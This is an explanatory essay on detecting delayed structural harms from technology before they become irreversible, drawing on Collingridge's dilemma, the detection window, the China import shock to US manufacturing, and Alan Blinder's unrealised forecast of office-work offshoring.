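# Detecting delayed structural harms from technology before they become irreversible

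## What delayed structural harms are and why they are hard to catch in time

A delayed structural harm is damage that a technology does by changing incentives or institutions, and that shows up years after the cause began. It can happen without any malfunction or intent to harm. A new tool or source of supply makes one way of doing things cheaper than another, people respond sensibly, and a decade or two later a region has lost its main industry or a town has lost its newspaper. Recent candidates include the loss of US factory jobs to Chinese imports, the collapse of local news, and the effects of social media on teenagers. Another candidate, the mass offshoring of office work that some economists predicted in the 2000s, never happened. The practical question is whether anyone can recognise such a harm in time to act.

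### Neither accident nor misuse

The word "structural" comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short policy essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They objected to sorting the risks of AI into misuse, where a person uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer. Their main example is the European railways. On one prominent account, the railways helped cause the First World War even though the trains ran as their designers intended, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example still illustrates the category.

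They also offer a rough test, which is to ask whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. A better-motivated user would have greatly reduced the chance of misuse, and a more careful engineer the chance of an accident. In a structural case, the risk would stay about the same because the next person in that position would face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. One of their examples for AI is that workers could be displaced if AI makes it increasingly attractive to replace them with capital.

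The boundaries of structural harm are loose. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The death would ordinarily be called an accident, but its causes lay largely in incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, accepts that structural risks overlap with accident and misuse risks.

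The original account leaves out delay, which is a bigger problem for detection than the overlap. Some structural harms are impossible to overlook, such as a war that begins because of railway timetables. Others are easy to miss, such as a profession slowly ceasing to train its successors, because no single event prompts an investigation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) describes an imbalance that makes this worse. The benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and to go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and late, and to fall on everyone together. The people who benefit therefore know what they could lose from regulation, while the people harmed may not know for years that they have lost anything.

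### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave this problem of timing its best-known form in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not foresee the polluted air or the leaded fuel. Today the damage is well known, but the system is very hard to change.

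Collingridge calls this hardening entrenchment and explains it mainly by interdependence. Other technologies and habits grow up around the new one, until changing it means changing them as well. Once a city has put its shops, schools and workplaces a drive apart, any decision about cars affects all of them. Parson adds a political cause, which is that groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and defend it.

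Genus and Stirling find further obstacles in Collingridge's less-read chapters. Competitors race to perfect the same design and stop exploring others. Experts whose work serves the incumbent industry shield it from criticism. Long lead times, big units and specialised infrastructure make mistakes in large-scale technologies slow and expensive to correct. The hedging circle, as Collingridge called it, is the most awkward obstacle for anyone trying to detect the danger from data. Energy planners build capacity in case demand grows, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the growth then seems to confirm the forecast.

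Leaded petrol is a useful example, although its harm was chemical and not structural. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace the case from the 1920s, when General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up a company to make the additive. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. For several decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. Between 50 and 70 years passed before the United States and then Europe phased the fuel out. Henderson's early and correct warning shows that the ignorance in the first half of Collingridge's dilemma is not inevitable, but he had no power to act on what he knew.

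Parson goes further and argues that the strict form of the dilemma is false. Industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control since the 1970s, often because a new machine did its damage through a familiar pollutant. Even nuclear power, Collingridge's prime example, has a good safety record in Parson's judgement, partly because there are few plants and because a general dread of failure silences opposition to strict rules. The remaining difficult cases are technologies whose harm depends on how people respond to them and technologies that are hard to define. His examples are the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents, and artificial intelligence. Delayed structural harms always depend on people's responses, so Parson's reasons for optimism mostly do not apply to them.

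### Collingridge's remedy, and what it means for early warning

Collingridge responded to his own dilemma by recommending technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, rather than by asking for better forecasts. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge advances through the discovery of error, and he assumed that people decide about new technologies in ignorance and will make mistakes. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake costs little while it lasts. In practice this favours low fixed costs, many small installations over a few enormous ones, and keeping several technical options available, even if that sacrifices some economies of scale.

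This is a serious objection to relying on early detection. If nobody can foresee the effects that matter, money spent on a warning system goes toward a problem that can't be solved. The system may even do harm, because a society that trusts its warnings has less reason to keep its decisions about technology reversible.

Genus and Stirling think that later writers have cited Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they have engaged with the argument behind it, and that many reduce him to an advocate of constant monitoring. On their reading, he wanted people to judge a technology by qualities they can inspect now, such as its flexibility, its reversibility and the openness of decisions about it, and to give projected outcomes much less weight. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched. They think his account is incomplete because he never explained how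 to identify the people a technology will affect or how to give them real influence against established interests. His preference for small steps is also a poor fit for problems such as climate change, which seem to need fast, large ones.

Croy's criticism is more damaging. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody had yet imagined. Developers can't act on the advice to stay correctable without some forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could put an end to new technologies altogether. Croy more modestly proposes that developers keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue, and that they treat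 prediction as a matter of degree, since the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908.

Croy seems right about this, and the point leaves a role for detection, though a smaller one than its advocates might want. Collingridge's own definition requires people to discover mistakes quickly, which means detecting harm in progress rather than in the distant future. The discovery then has to reach someone who can act on it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions govern their use of AI, gives the example of an advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. Such a panel can raise awareness, but it doesn't give the institution any ability to correct itself.

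### What makes a harm irreversible

All of this assumes that some harms become impossible, or nearly impossible, to undo. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way and even an afternoon spent playing tennis can't be recovered. A loss is strictly irreversible when no amount of money can undo it, as when a species goes extinct. Many other losses can be undone but are, in his phrase, "difficult and expensive to reverse". Leaded petrol caused losses of both kinds. Children's blood lead fell quickly once refiners changed the fuel, but lead remains in soils and sediments, and most of the damage to children already exposed is permanent.

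The loss of an institution is seldom strictly irreversible, since anyone may found a newspaper or reopen a workshop. The loss usually lasts because rebuilding is prohibitively expensive, and that expense has three main sources.

Lost skill is one delayed structural harm. Experienced workers pass on their skills by working beside beginners. If employers stop taking beginners on, nothing seems wrong for years because the experienced staff are still there. Once they retire, reviving the skill requires teachers as well as pupils, and employers can't use money to shorten the twenty years it takes to develop a teacher with that much experience.

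Harm from lost funding develops faster. Many institutions fund useful work with income that people pay for another reason, as newspapers funded reporting with advertising. When a technology diverts that income, the work loses its funding even if the public values it as much as before. If the institution closes, a successor has to find new money and rebuild an audience from nothing, whereas a subsidy to the old institution would have had to cover only a shortfall.

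The third source is other systems' dependence on the new one, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described. An office that has redesigned its forms, staffing and deadlines around a piece of software cannot simply switch it off, even if every former employee is willing to return.

The point of no return is the time after which undoing a harm costs far more than preventing it would have, or after which nobody can undo it at all. When the date is defined by cost, it depends partly on a judgement about what people would be willing to pay, so measurement alone can't determine it. Sunstein recommends responding to such uncertainty by paying to keep options open. For example, a hospital might keep training a few people in a task that a machine now performs, even though it may never need them. He contrasts this approach, "act, then learn", with the more tempting "wait and learn", which is sensible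 only if the thing at stake will still be there after the learning.

### The detection window

A leading indicator moves before a harm happens, and a lagging indicator moves only afterwards. In the electrical trade, the number of apprentices starting this year is a leading indicator of trouble, while the number of experienced electricians in a country is a lagging one. A miss is a harm that came without warning, or whose warning nobody heeded in time. Leaded petrol counts as a miss even though Henderson warned about it. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that did not come.

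The detection window is the time available to notice a harm, which equals the time until the point of no return minus the time needed to respond. Suppose a technology starts spreading in year 0 and the point of no return falls in year 12. Legislators need 3 years to pass a law, and the law needs 4 more to have its effect, so the warning must come by year 12 − 3 − 4 = 5. A study that needs ten years of outcomes cannot report before year 10, even if researchers begin on the first day. The law would then pass in year 13 and have its effect in year 17, five years too late. This would be true even of a flawless study, and a larger sample would not help, because the delay comes from waiting for the outcomes.

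Changing the assumptions shows where time can be gained or lost:

| Point of no return | Years to pass a law | Years for it to work | Latest useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 12 | 3 | 4 | Year 5 |
| Year 12 | 1 | 4 | Year 7 |
| Year 17 | 3 | 4 | Year 10 |
| Year 9 | 3 | 4 | Year 2 |
| Year 6 | 3 | 4 | None in time |

In this example, a faster legislature adds two years. Moving the point of no return from year 12 to year 17 adds five, which is just enough to make the ten-year study useful. Collingridge's remedy works this way, because people who can still withdraw from a technology have longer to find out whether they should. In the last row he is simply right, since the response takes longer than the time available and no indicator, however good, can help.

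Ecologists have met that case in lakes and fisheries, which can flip abruptly into a degraded state. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, used a fishery model to test whether statistical warning signs appear early enough for managers to prevent the change. The answer depended on the remedy, because managers can cut fishing quickly but a built-up shoreline recovers slowly. Environmental Research Web (2009) reported that shoreline restoration would have to begin at least 45 years before the shift. Biggs and her colleagues concluded that researchers should work out in advance which level of an indicator is critical, instead of merely looking for change, and that governments should learn to respond faster. Even then, some shifts come without warning. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* lists the conditions under which the signals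 fail, including rapid pressure on the system and imprecise observation, and a society is probably harder to observe precisely than a lake.

A warning in year 5 also rests on weaker evidence than one in year 10, so it is more likely to be a false alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, calls this trade-off the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too soon, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

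## Manufacturing job loss from Chinese imports: a harm economists missed

Chinese exports to rich countries had been growing since the early 1990s, and they surged after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. American towns that made furniture, clothing and shoes lost factories, and many never replaced the jobs. Most economists had expected trade with China to bring a small national gain, with losses spread too thinly to do any one place much harm. The article that changed their minds appeared in 2013, about three years after Chinese competition had stopped intensifying. Most economists missed the harm, although one at a Washington think tank had forecast heavy job losses in 2000, using figures from the government's own study.

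### The government's model

In December 1998 the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, asked the U.S. International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to estimate how China's joining the World Trade Organization would affect the American economy. The Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) estimated that the deal would raise US exports to China by 10.1% and imports from China by 6.9%, and would change national output and wages by less than 0.05% each.

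The Commission's staff used a computable general equilibrium model, which is a set of equations representing all the markets in an economy. They started from a database of what 14 regions of the world produced, bought and traded in 40 industries, adjusted to 1998. Then they cut China's tariffs in the model to the levels China had offered in April 1999. This let Chinese firms in the model buy foreign parts more cheaply and so sell their goods abroad for less. Any industry whose costs exceeded its revenue shrank, and its workers and capital moved to growing industries. The staff used a computer to find the prices at which supply equalled demand in every market, including labour. The forecast was the difference between this new balance and the old one.

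The 6.9% figure is an estimate of how much more Americans would have bought from China in 1998 if the tariff cuts had already taken full effect. It describes a one-off change, and the Commission warned against reading it as a projection.

This model could not show local job loss because the staff treated the United States as a single region, so a job lost in North Carolina and a job gained in Seattle cancelled out. They also assumed that workers could move between industries easily and without cost. The model required the labour market to balance, which meant assuming that everyone who lost a factory job found other work. The study therefore could not test whether a laid-off furniture worker would find another job. The Commission acknowledged that its results showed long-run adjustments and left out short-run effects.

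The model did identify the industries most likely to suffer. Output would fall by 1.9% in footwear and leather, by 1.2% in clothing, and by 1.0% in a residual group that included toys. The staff separately simulated the end of US import quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, and China's share of American clothing imports rose by about 18 percentage points. They thought the data too poor to publish the effect on American jobs in those two industries, so the official study gave no job figures for some of the workers most at risk. Stephen Koplan, one of the commissioners, objected in a separate statement and urged the Commission to keep trying. The two industries employed nearly 1.4 million people, or 7.3% of all manufacturing workers, and the Trade Representative had specifically asked about employment by industry.

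### A forecast of losses in every state

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the trade unions, used the same percentages to make a much more pessimistic forecast. Early in 2000, Robert Scott calculated in *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal* that growing trade deficits with China could eliminate 817,000 American jobs over the next decade, net of those created by exports. In May, the institute's follow-up, *China and the States*, raised the figure to 872,091 by 2010. It projected that 742,201 of these losses would be in manufacturing and that every state would lose jobs.

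Scott reached these totals by treating the Commission's one-off changes as annual growth rates. The Commission had estimated a single increase of $2.7 billion in exports and $4.4 billion in imports. Over eleven years, exports growing at 10.1% a year almost triple, and imports growing at 6.4% a year roughly double. The second paper used 6.4% for imports where the Commission had printed 6.9%, which slightly lowered the forecast deficit. Imports from China were already about six times as large as exports, so the deficit kept widening even though exports grew faster. In Scott's second paper it grew by $47 billion in 1987 prices.

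Scott was open about this step, which he took to account for the rapid growth in trade already under way that the Commission had ignored. Gary Hufbauer and Daniel Rosen, who disputed the Economic Policy Institute's figures, called the result "an absurd extrapolation of an exaggerated bilateral deficit", a charge the institute reprinted in order to rebut it. They were right on the narrow point about extrapolation. Scott's subtitle claimed that the administration's own analysis suggested spiralling deficits, but the analysis did not suggest that.

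He converted trade into jobs using a government table that shows how many workers in each of 183 industries it takes to produce a given value of goods. He then divided each industry's national job loss among the states according to their share of its workers. Every state has some workers in industries that compete with imports, so the method was almost bound to produce losses in all fifty. That result suited a campaign aimed at Congress, but the differences between states were more informative. The forecast showed California losing 84,294 jobs, North Carolina 47,151 and Tennessee 38,098. Relative to population, the losses in North Carolina and Tennessee were more than twice California's. Both states are in the part of the Southeast that Chinese competition later hit hardest.

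The institute openly opposed the deal and ended its paper by saying that the country deserved a better one. Meanwhile, the White House issued its own state-by-state reports, promising new export and job opportunities in all fifty states. A member of Congress who received both sets of papers had good reason to discount each as advocacy. Congress approved permanent normal trade relations with China later that year.

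### The forecasts against the outcome

Even Scott, the most alarmed forecaster, was too optimistic. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that between 2000 and 2012 US imports of Chinese manufactures rose by $292 billion in 2015 prices, while exports of manufactures to China rose by $71 billion. The gap therefore widened by $221 billion, about twice what Scott's growth rates imply for those years after adjusting for inflation. He forecast that imports would eliminate about 1.15 million jobs, before subtracting the jobs gained from exports. In a 2016 article, Acemoglu, Autor and three co-authors estimated that Chinese competition led to the loss of between 2.0 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011.

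Scott was right about the direction, but his total was too low because he borrowed a growth rate that implied imports from China would only double in the eleven years after 1999. His own paper showed that they had tripled in real terms between 1992 and 1999.

The Commission's forecast is harder to judge. It estimated what one set of tariff cuts would add, and the later surge in imports does not refute it, because most of that surge had other causes. Chinese workers were moving from farms to cities and from state-owned to private firms, foreign companies were building export plants, and output per worker in Chinese manufacturing grew by 8.0% a year between 1998 and 2007. But Congress was also giving up its annual review of China's trade status, which made it less risky for companies to move production there. The Commission correctly noted that the deal required no change in American tariffs,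 but its model worked only through tariffs and so could not account for this effect.

The 6.9% estimate could therefore have been accurate and still useless as a warning. The Trade Representative had asked how the agreement would affect the national economy, and nobody in government had commissioned a study of how Chinese competition as a whole would affect particular places.

### Measuring exposure place by place

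David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson took up that question in their 2013 article and later extended the analysis to 2019. Their unit is the commuting zone, a group of US counties within which most residents both live and work. There are 722 of them in the continental United States. They gave each zone an exposure score:

exposure of zone i = 100 × Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ × ΔMⱼ ÷ Aⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the share of the zone's workers employed in industry j at the start of the period. ΔMⱼ is the increase in US imports of that industry's products from China, and Aⱼ is the initial size of the American market for them (domestic shipments plus imports minus exports). The sum runs over all industries. Only the employment share is specific to the zone. Because the import figures are national, a zone can score highly even if it receives no Chinese imports itself, as long as its workers make products that China has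 begun to sell elsewhere in the US.

Suppose Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20% of the American furniture market, and no other industry faces new competition. Millford and Lakeside are two invented towns, each with 50,000 working-age adults and 35,000 jobs. Furniture accounts for 30% of the jobs in Millford and 2% in Lakeside, so their exposure scores are 0.30 × 20 = 6.0 and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. Millford's factories then lay off 3,000 people, while Lakeside's exporters and offices add 3,000 workers.

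| | Millford | Lakeside | Both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | 6.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Employment rate before | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Employment rate after | 64% | 76% | 70% |

The combined employment rate is still 70%, as it would be if all 3,000 furniture workers had moved to Lakeside and taken the new jobs. An economist looking only at the total cannot tell that smooth adjustment from one in which the furniture workers stay out of work and other people take the new jobs. Similarly, the actual national employment rate rose by 0.19 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, so the harm was not visible in it.

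A simple comparison of high-scoring and low-scoring zones could still mislead. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports and local furniture jobs may rise together, which would hide the damage from competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to estimate how much of the growth in US imports came from changes in China. If Chinese furniture exports rise in all those countries at once, American tastes are unlikely to be the cause. They also controlled for each zone's overall share of manufacturing jobs, so that they were comparing places with similar amounts of manufacturing but different products.

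### What happened to the exposed places

On average, Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age adults with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55% of the total fall. It lowered the overall employment rate by about 86% as much. That figure is the midpoint of two estimates, 97% from data that count jobs and 74% from surveys that count people in work. On either estimate, most of the lost factory jobs were not replaced by other local jobs.

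Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but employment and income in the exposed zones were still depressed in 2019. Few people left, and only immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39 clearly fell in number. Extra government money came mostly through Social Security and Medicare, which people of working age can generally draw only if they are too ill or disabled to hold a job, so much of this help went to people who had left work for good. Spending on programmes for poor households hardly rose.

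Newer trade models divided the country into regions, but they also underestimated the scale of the problem. Standard versions produce only about a quarter of the variation in regional income that Autor and colleagues found. The same models show a small gain for the United States as a whole. The three economists accept that result, but add that a substantial number of zones probably became poorer in absolute terms, even on generous estimates of how much consumers saved on cheap Chinese goods.

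The same exposure did much more harm in zones with few graduates. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of zones, with scores of 4.4 and 3.4. In 2000, 43% of working-age adults in North Hickory had a manufacturing job and 15.6% had a degree. In Raleigh-Cary the figures were 17% and 34.2%. Across the country, each extra point of exposure in zones with few graduates cut the share of adults in manufacturing by 1.74 percentage points and the share in any job by 2.47, so shops and services were losing workers too. In zones with many graduates, the overall employment rate eventually rose, though more because people moved away than because employers created jobs. Scott's table gave one number for the whole of North Carolina, so it could not have shown the difference between Hickory and Raleigh.

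### Why economists missed it

Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel Prize for his work on trade, helped form the 1990s consensus that trade with poorer countries had done only modest harm to unskilled workers. In *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, Krugman (2019) still considers that conclusion about right for its time, when rich countries' imports of manufactures from developing countries were only about 2% of their GDP. But developing countries' exports of manufactures have since tripled as a share of the world economy. Economists' models at the time also left out trade deficits, and Krugman estimates that the growing US deficit explains more than half of the roughly 20% fall in factory employment between 1997 and 2005.

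He blames himself most for asking, as other economists did, how trade affected broad classes of people, such as everyone without a degree, and paying little attention to workers in particular industries and towns. In partial defence, he says that nobody could have known how fast trade would grow. That excuse is fair for a paper written in 1995, but weaker for the profession in 2000, when imports from China had already tripled in seven years.

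Adrian Wood, an Oxford economist, argued in 1994 that trade with the developing world was hurting less-skilled workers in rich countries, but by 2000 most of his colleagues thought new technology was the main cause of the harm. In *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect*, Wood (2018) blames a theory that assumed workers could move freely within a country, which led economists to forget that particular localities often bear most of the harm. He concedes that both sides recommended much the same policies, but thinks the consensus led governments to give the problem less attention because they had less reason to fear a backlash against trade.

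*Righting Globalization's Wrongs* (Hanson, 2026) describes how American manufacturing moved over the twentieth century from big cities to smaller towns that often depended on one industry, so import competition hit a few places hard. Factory jobs had also paid people without degrees more than they could earn elsewhere. When a whole town lost that extra pay at once, its shop spending, house prices and tax revenue also fell. Economists had expected workers to leave for places with better prospects, but older and less-educated workers seldom move, and the adjustment can take decades.

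Hanson's account is more useful than Krugman's for detecting the next case. On Krugman's account, foreseeing the harm would have required predicting the volume of trade. Most of what Hanson describes was on record before China joined the WTO. In the early 1990s, labour economists documented the lasting pay cuts that follow mass layoffs, and any atlas of American industry showed where the furniture factories were, but trade economists had not connected the two.

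### The critics, and who recovered

Some economists and free-trade advocates, including writers at the libertarian Cato Institute, think the China shock has been exaggerated. American employers create and destroy millions of jobs every year, so losing two million over a decade can look like ordinary turnover. Autor and colleagues answer that turnover normally spreads across the country, whereas these losses hit a limited number of towns within a few years, and workers laid off in a collapsing local economy have nowhere nearby to apply.

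Automation or imports from other countries would probably have closed some of the factories anyway, since manufacturing's share of employment had been falling for decades. But the zones most exposed to automation were mostly not the ones most exposed to Chinese imports, and technical change did not suddenly speed up after 2001. Even if the factories would all have closed eventually, a decline spread over thirty years would have let many workers keep their jobs until retirement.

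A better objection is that exports created jobs too. Robert Feenstra and Akira Sasahara estimated in 2018 that growth in US goods exports between 1995 and 2011 added demand for 3.7 million jobs, while Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 million. Wood, discussing closely related work by Feenstra, points out that such results look less negative partly because they compare imports from one country with exports to every country. The comparison still matters because the exposure method measures only how much worse one zone did than another, so estimating national job losses from it requires further assumptions. But the export jobs did little for the towns hurt by imports because, in Hanson's account, they went largely to other people.

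The import figures are also flawed, because they count a phone assembled in China from Japanese and Korean parts entirely as a Chinese import. Between 1995 and 2005, plants doing this kind of processing for multinational companies produced 55% of China's manufactured exports, and Autor and colleagues could not separate their output from the rest. The type of import seems to matter. In French data, imports that competed directly with a firm's own products reduced its employment, while imports of parts it could use did not. An exposure score that combines both kinds of import will flag some places as harmed when they are benefiting.

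In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson, Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler used tax and census records to follow individual workers. After 2010, the number of jobs in places exposed to Chinese imports more than recovered, although the share of adults in work stayed low. The new jobs went mostly to young adults who had been too young to work when the factories closed, and to immigrants taking their first American job. Many of these jobs were in low-paid services such as retail and hospitality. Former factory workers took few of them. Most stayed in the area, and their earnings never fully recovered.

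Judging by job counts, these towns would therefore appear to have recovered by 2019, although the people who had been hurt were still worse off. Pittsburgh, which lost its steel industry after 1970 and now has hospitals and robotics firms, is the usual example of renewal. Hanson notes that this change took more than a generation, and that several other industrial towns never made one.

### What anyone could have known in 2000

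The data needed to calculate exposure scores were available in 2000. Researchers had published the map of commuting zones by 1996, official statistics recorded local employment by industry, and trade data recorded Chinese imports by product. Autor and colleagues later calculated that average exposure rose by 0.94 percentage points per decade between 1991 and 2000, compared with 1.35 points per decade between 2000 and 2007. So before Congress voted, Chinese competition was already building at about 70% of its 2000–2007 pace. National factory employment did not reveal this, since it had stayed roughly flat until the late 1990s.

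Scott's method, which allocated national job losses according to local employment shares, was similar to the later formula. To match it, he would mainly have needed smaller geographic areas and a separate import growth rate for each industry. The Commission's staff had already listed footwear, clothing and toys among the industries likely to lose. If someone had combined his method with their list, Congress could have seen a list of vulnerable towns before it voted.

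Such a list would have shown where the damage might fall, but its severity depended on whether laid-off workers would find other jobs or move, and the precedents conflicted. U.S. coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. Coal-mining areas lost jobs and earnings over those two decades while their populations hardly shrank, which was direct evidence against the assumption that workers would move easily. But the most obvious comparison, Japan, would have reassured an economist who checked it in 2000. Japanese exports of cars and electronics had surged between 1975 and 1985, and later research found no effect on employment rates in the exposed zones.

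The reassurance would have been false, because the places exposed to Japanese competition were different. They had relatively high incomes, many graduates and many patents. Of the 38 zones that suffered most from Chinese competition, 33 had more than a quarter of their employment in manufacturing in 2000, and 33 had a share of graduates below 20%. The census had recorded those facts too, though few people in 2000 would have known to check schooling.

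Waiting for proof used up most of the detection window. About 80% of the increase in exposure between 2000 and 2012 had happened by 2007. The 2013 article's data ended in 2007 and already showed a clear effect on manufacturing employment. Obtaining the data, analysing them and publishing the results took up the remaining six years. An agency that had scored the zones in 2000 and checked their employment rates every year could have reported much sooner.

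The government could have responded quickly, because the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization let the president restrict sudden surges of particular Chinese imports until 2013 without a new law. Presidents used this power only once, on tyres in 2009. Hanson lists such temporary tariffs, along with prompt and generous help for laid-off workers, among the measures that would have reduced the harm at the time. He considers both irrelevant now, since the factories are gone and the workers are old or retired.

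The evidence available in 2000 would have justified watching the most exposed towns closely and setting money aside for them, but not rejecting the agreement. A high exposure score shows only that a place or an occupation could be harmed. A few years later, the economist Alan Blinder used similar reasoning to warn of large losses of office jobs, which never happened.

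## Offshoring of office work: a warning that did not come true

In 2006 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that American office workers would soon face foreign competition, as factory workers already did. He later scored more than 800 occupations by how easily the work could move abroad, and concluded that 22% to 29% of US jobs were, or would become within a decade or two, "potentially offshorable". Ten years later, employment in the high-scoring occupations had grown about as fast as in the others. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do remotely, but many of those doing it remotely were Americans working from home.

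### Work that can travel down a wire

Economists had long assumed that countries could trade goods, which can be shipped, but not most services. In the Foreign Affairs article *Offshoring*, Blinder (2006) argued that the internet had made this rule obsolete. He said that trade in a service now depended on whether a worker could deliver it electronically with little or no loss of quality. He called services that can be delivered this way impersonal, and those that need the worker's presence personal.

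Blinder's division between safe and exposed jobs did not follow education level. Taxi drivers and airline pilots were both safe, while typists and financial analysts were both exposed, so sending more people to college would not protect them. He expected the exposed group to grow as communications improved and as India and China trained more workers. From broad industry totals, he guessed that 28 to 42 million service jobs would become vulnerable, two to three times the number of manufacturing jobs. He worried about a long and painful transition, though he did not predict mass unemployment and he opposed tariffs.

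### How Blinder scored the jobs

A year later, *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) replaced the guess with a count by occupation. Blinder and a research assistant read each occupation's entry in O*NET, a database of the tasks in American occupations, and asked up to three questions. Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States, as a child-minder must? If not, must the worker be near the rest of the team? If so, must the whole team be in the United States? They used the answers to place each occupation in one of four bands, then positioned it within the band mostly by its need for face-to-face contact.

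| Blinder's label | Score | Examples | Occupations | Workers in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | Programmers, data entry, actuaries | 59 | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | Most factory jobs, accountants | 151 | 20.7 million |
| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 74 | 8.8 million |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | Nurses, taxi drivers, farmers | 533 | 92.6 million |

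He then counted the jobs that scored 51 or higher, which came to 28.9 million, or 22.2% of the total. Lowering the cut-off to 37 raised the share to 25.6%, and lowering it to 26 raised it to 29.0%, or 37.8 million jobs. These totals include nearly all factory jobs as well as office work. Only about 6% of American workers were in the highly offshorable band.

Blinder acknowledged the method's weaknesses. The scores only rank occupations, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of moving offshore. They also depend on judgement. He hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently and reported that the two of them agreed about 80% of the time on whether a job could move at all, but his own table shows agreement on 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%. A purely mechanical index built from the same database hardly correlated with his ranking and rated telemarketing as one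 of the harder jobs to move.

### How an upper limit became a forecast

Blinder wrote in the paper's abstract, "I make no estimate of how many jobs will actually be offshored". He repeated the point several times, noting that America still had textile workers and steelworkers after decades of foreign competition.

Many readers dropped this limit. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blog post *Free Trade* (2007), described his figures as "job-loss estimates" that were electrifying Democratic presidential candidates. Barack Obama spent an hour with him. Another blog post, *Alan Blinder reconsiders free trade* (2007), summarised the Journal's article as saying that the new technology might put 40 million Americans out of work over 20 years. The Economic Policy Institute, which had campaigned against the China trade deal, was more careful. Its analysts wrote in *Characteristics of offshorable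 jobs* that 25 to 30 million jobs "could potentially be offshored", and argued that the mere option of hiring abroad would hold down pay.

Blinder was partly responsible for the confusion. In a second paper, *Offshoring* (2007), he denied that 30 to 40 million Americans would lose their jobs, but he also expected "tens of millions" of jobs to be lost over a transition lasting decades, before counting any new jobs. This was a vague forecast of actual losses, and readers could understandably connect it with the 30 to 40 million. Richard Baldwin, a trade economist, complained in VoxEU's *How many jobs are onshorable* that economists were letting the media misread the numbers.

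### What the critics said

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the first article within months. ITIF's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006) argued that Blinder had overstated the likely losses, probably by a factor of ten. According to ITIF, he had counted too many jobs as tradable, assumed too many of those would leave, and ignored the jobs that growing service exports would create. ITIF also misread him as predicting that one in three American jobs would be shipped overseas.

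Blinder's reply focused on a weaker claim in the ITIF paper, that jobs safe from offshoring in 2006 would probably still be safe in twenty years. He was right to reject it, since communications were bound to improve. But the objection about how many tradable jobs would actually leave did not depend on that claim, and he had no estimate to answer it with.

Jagdish Bhagwati, Arvind Panagariya and T.N. Srinivasan had argued in 2004 that offshoring was ordinary trade, with the usual gains and effects on jobs and wages. They expected the number of jobs moving each year to stay tiny for the next decade. They also thought India and China would take decades to add 300 million skilled workers. Blinder accepted that timescale but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that if even a fifth of those workers competed for American jobs, that would be 60 million people.

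Trade in services also runs in both directions. Mankiw (2007), in *Blinder on Offshoring*, pointed out that the same 30 to 40 million jobs were "equally onshorable", because foreigners could now buy the work of American accountants and programmers. Baldwin added that the United States already sold more computing and business services abroad than it bought. Blinder agreed that some work would come to the United States, but expected the country to lose more than it gained for years.

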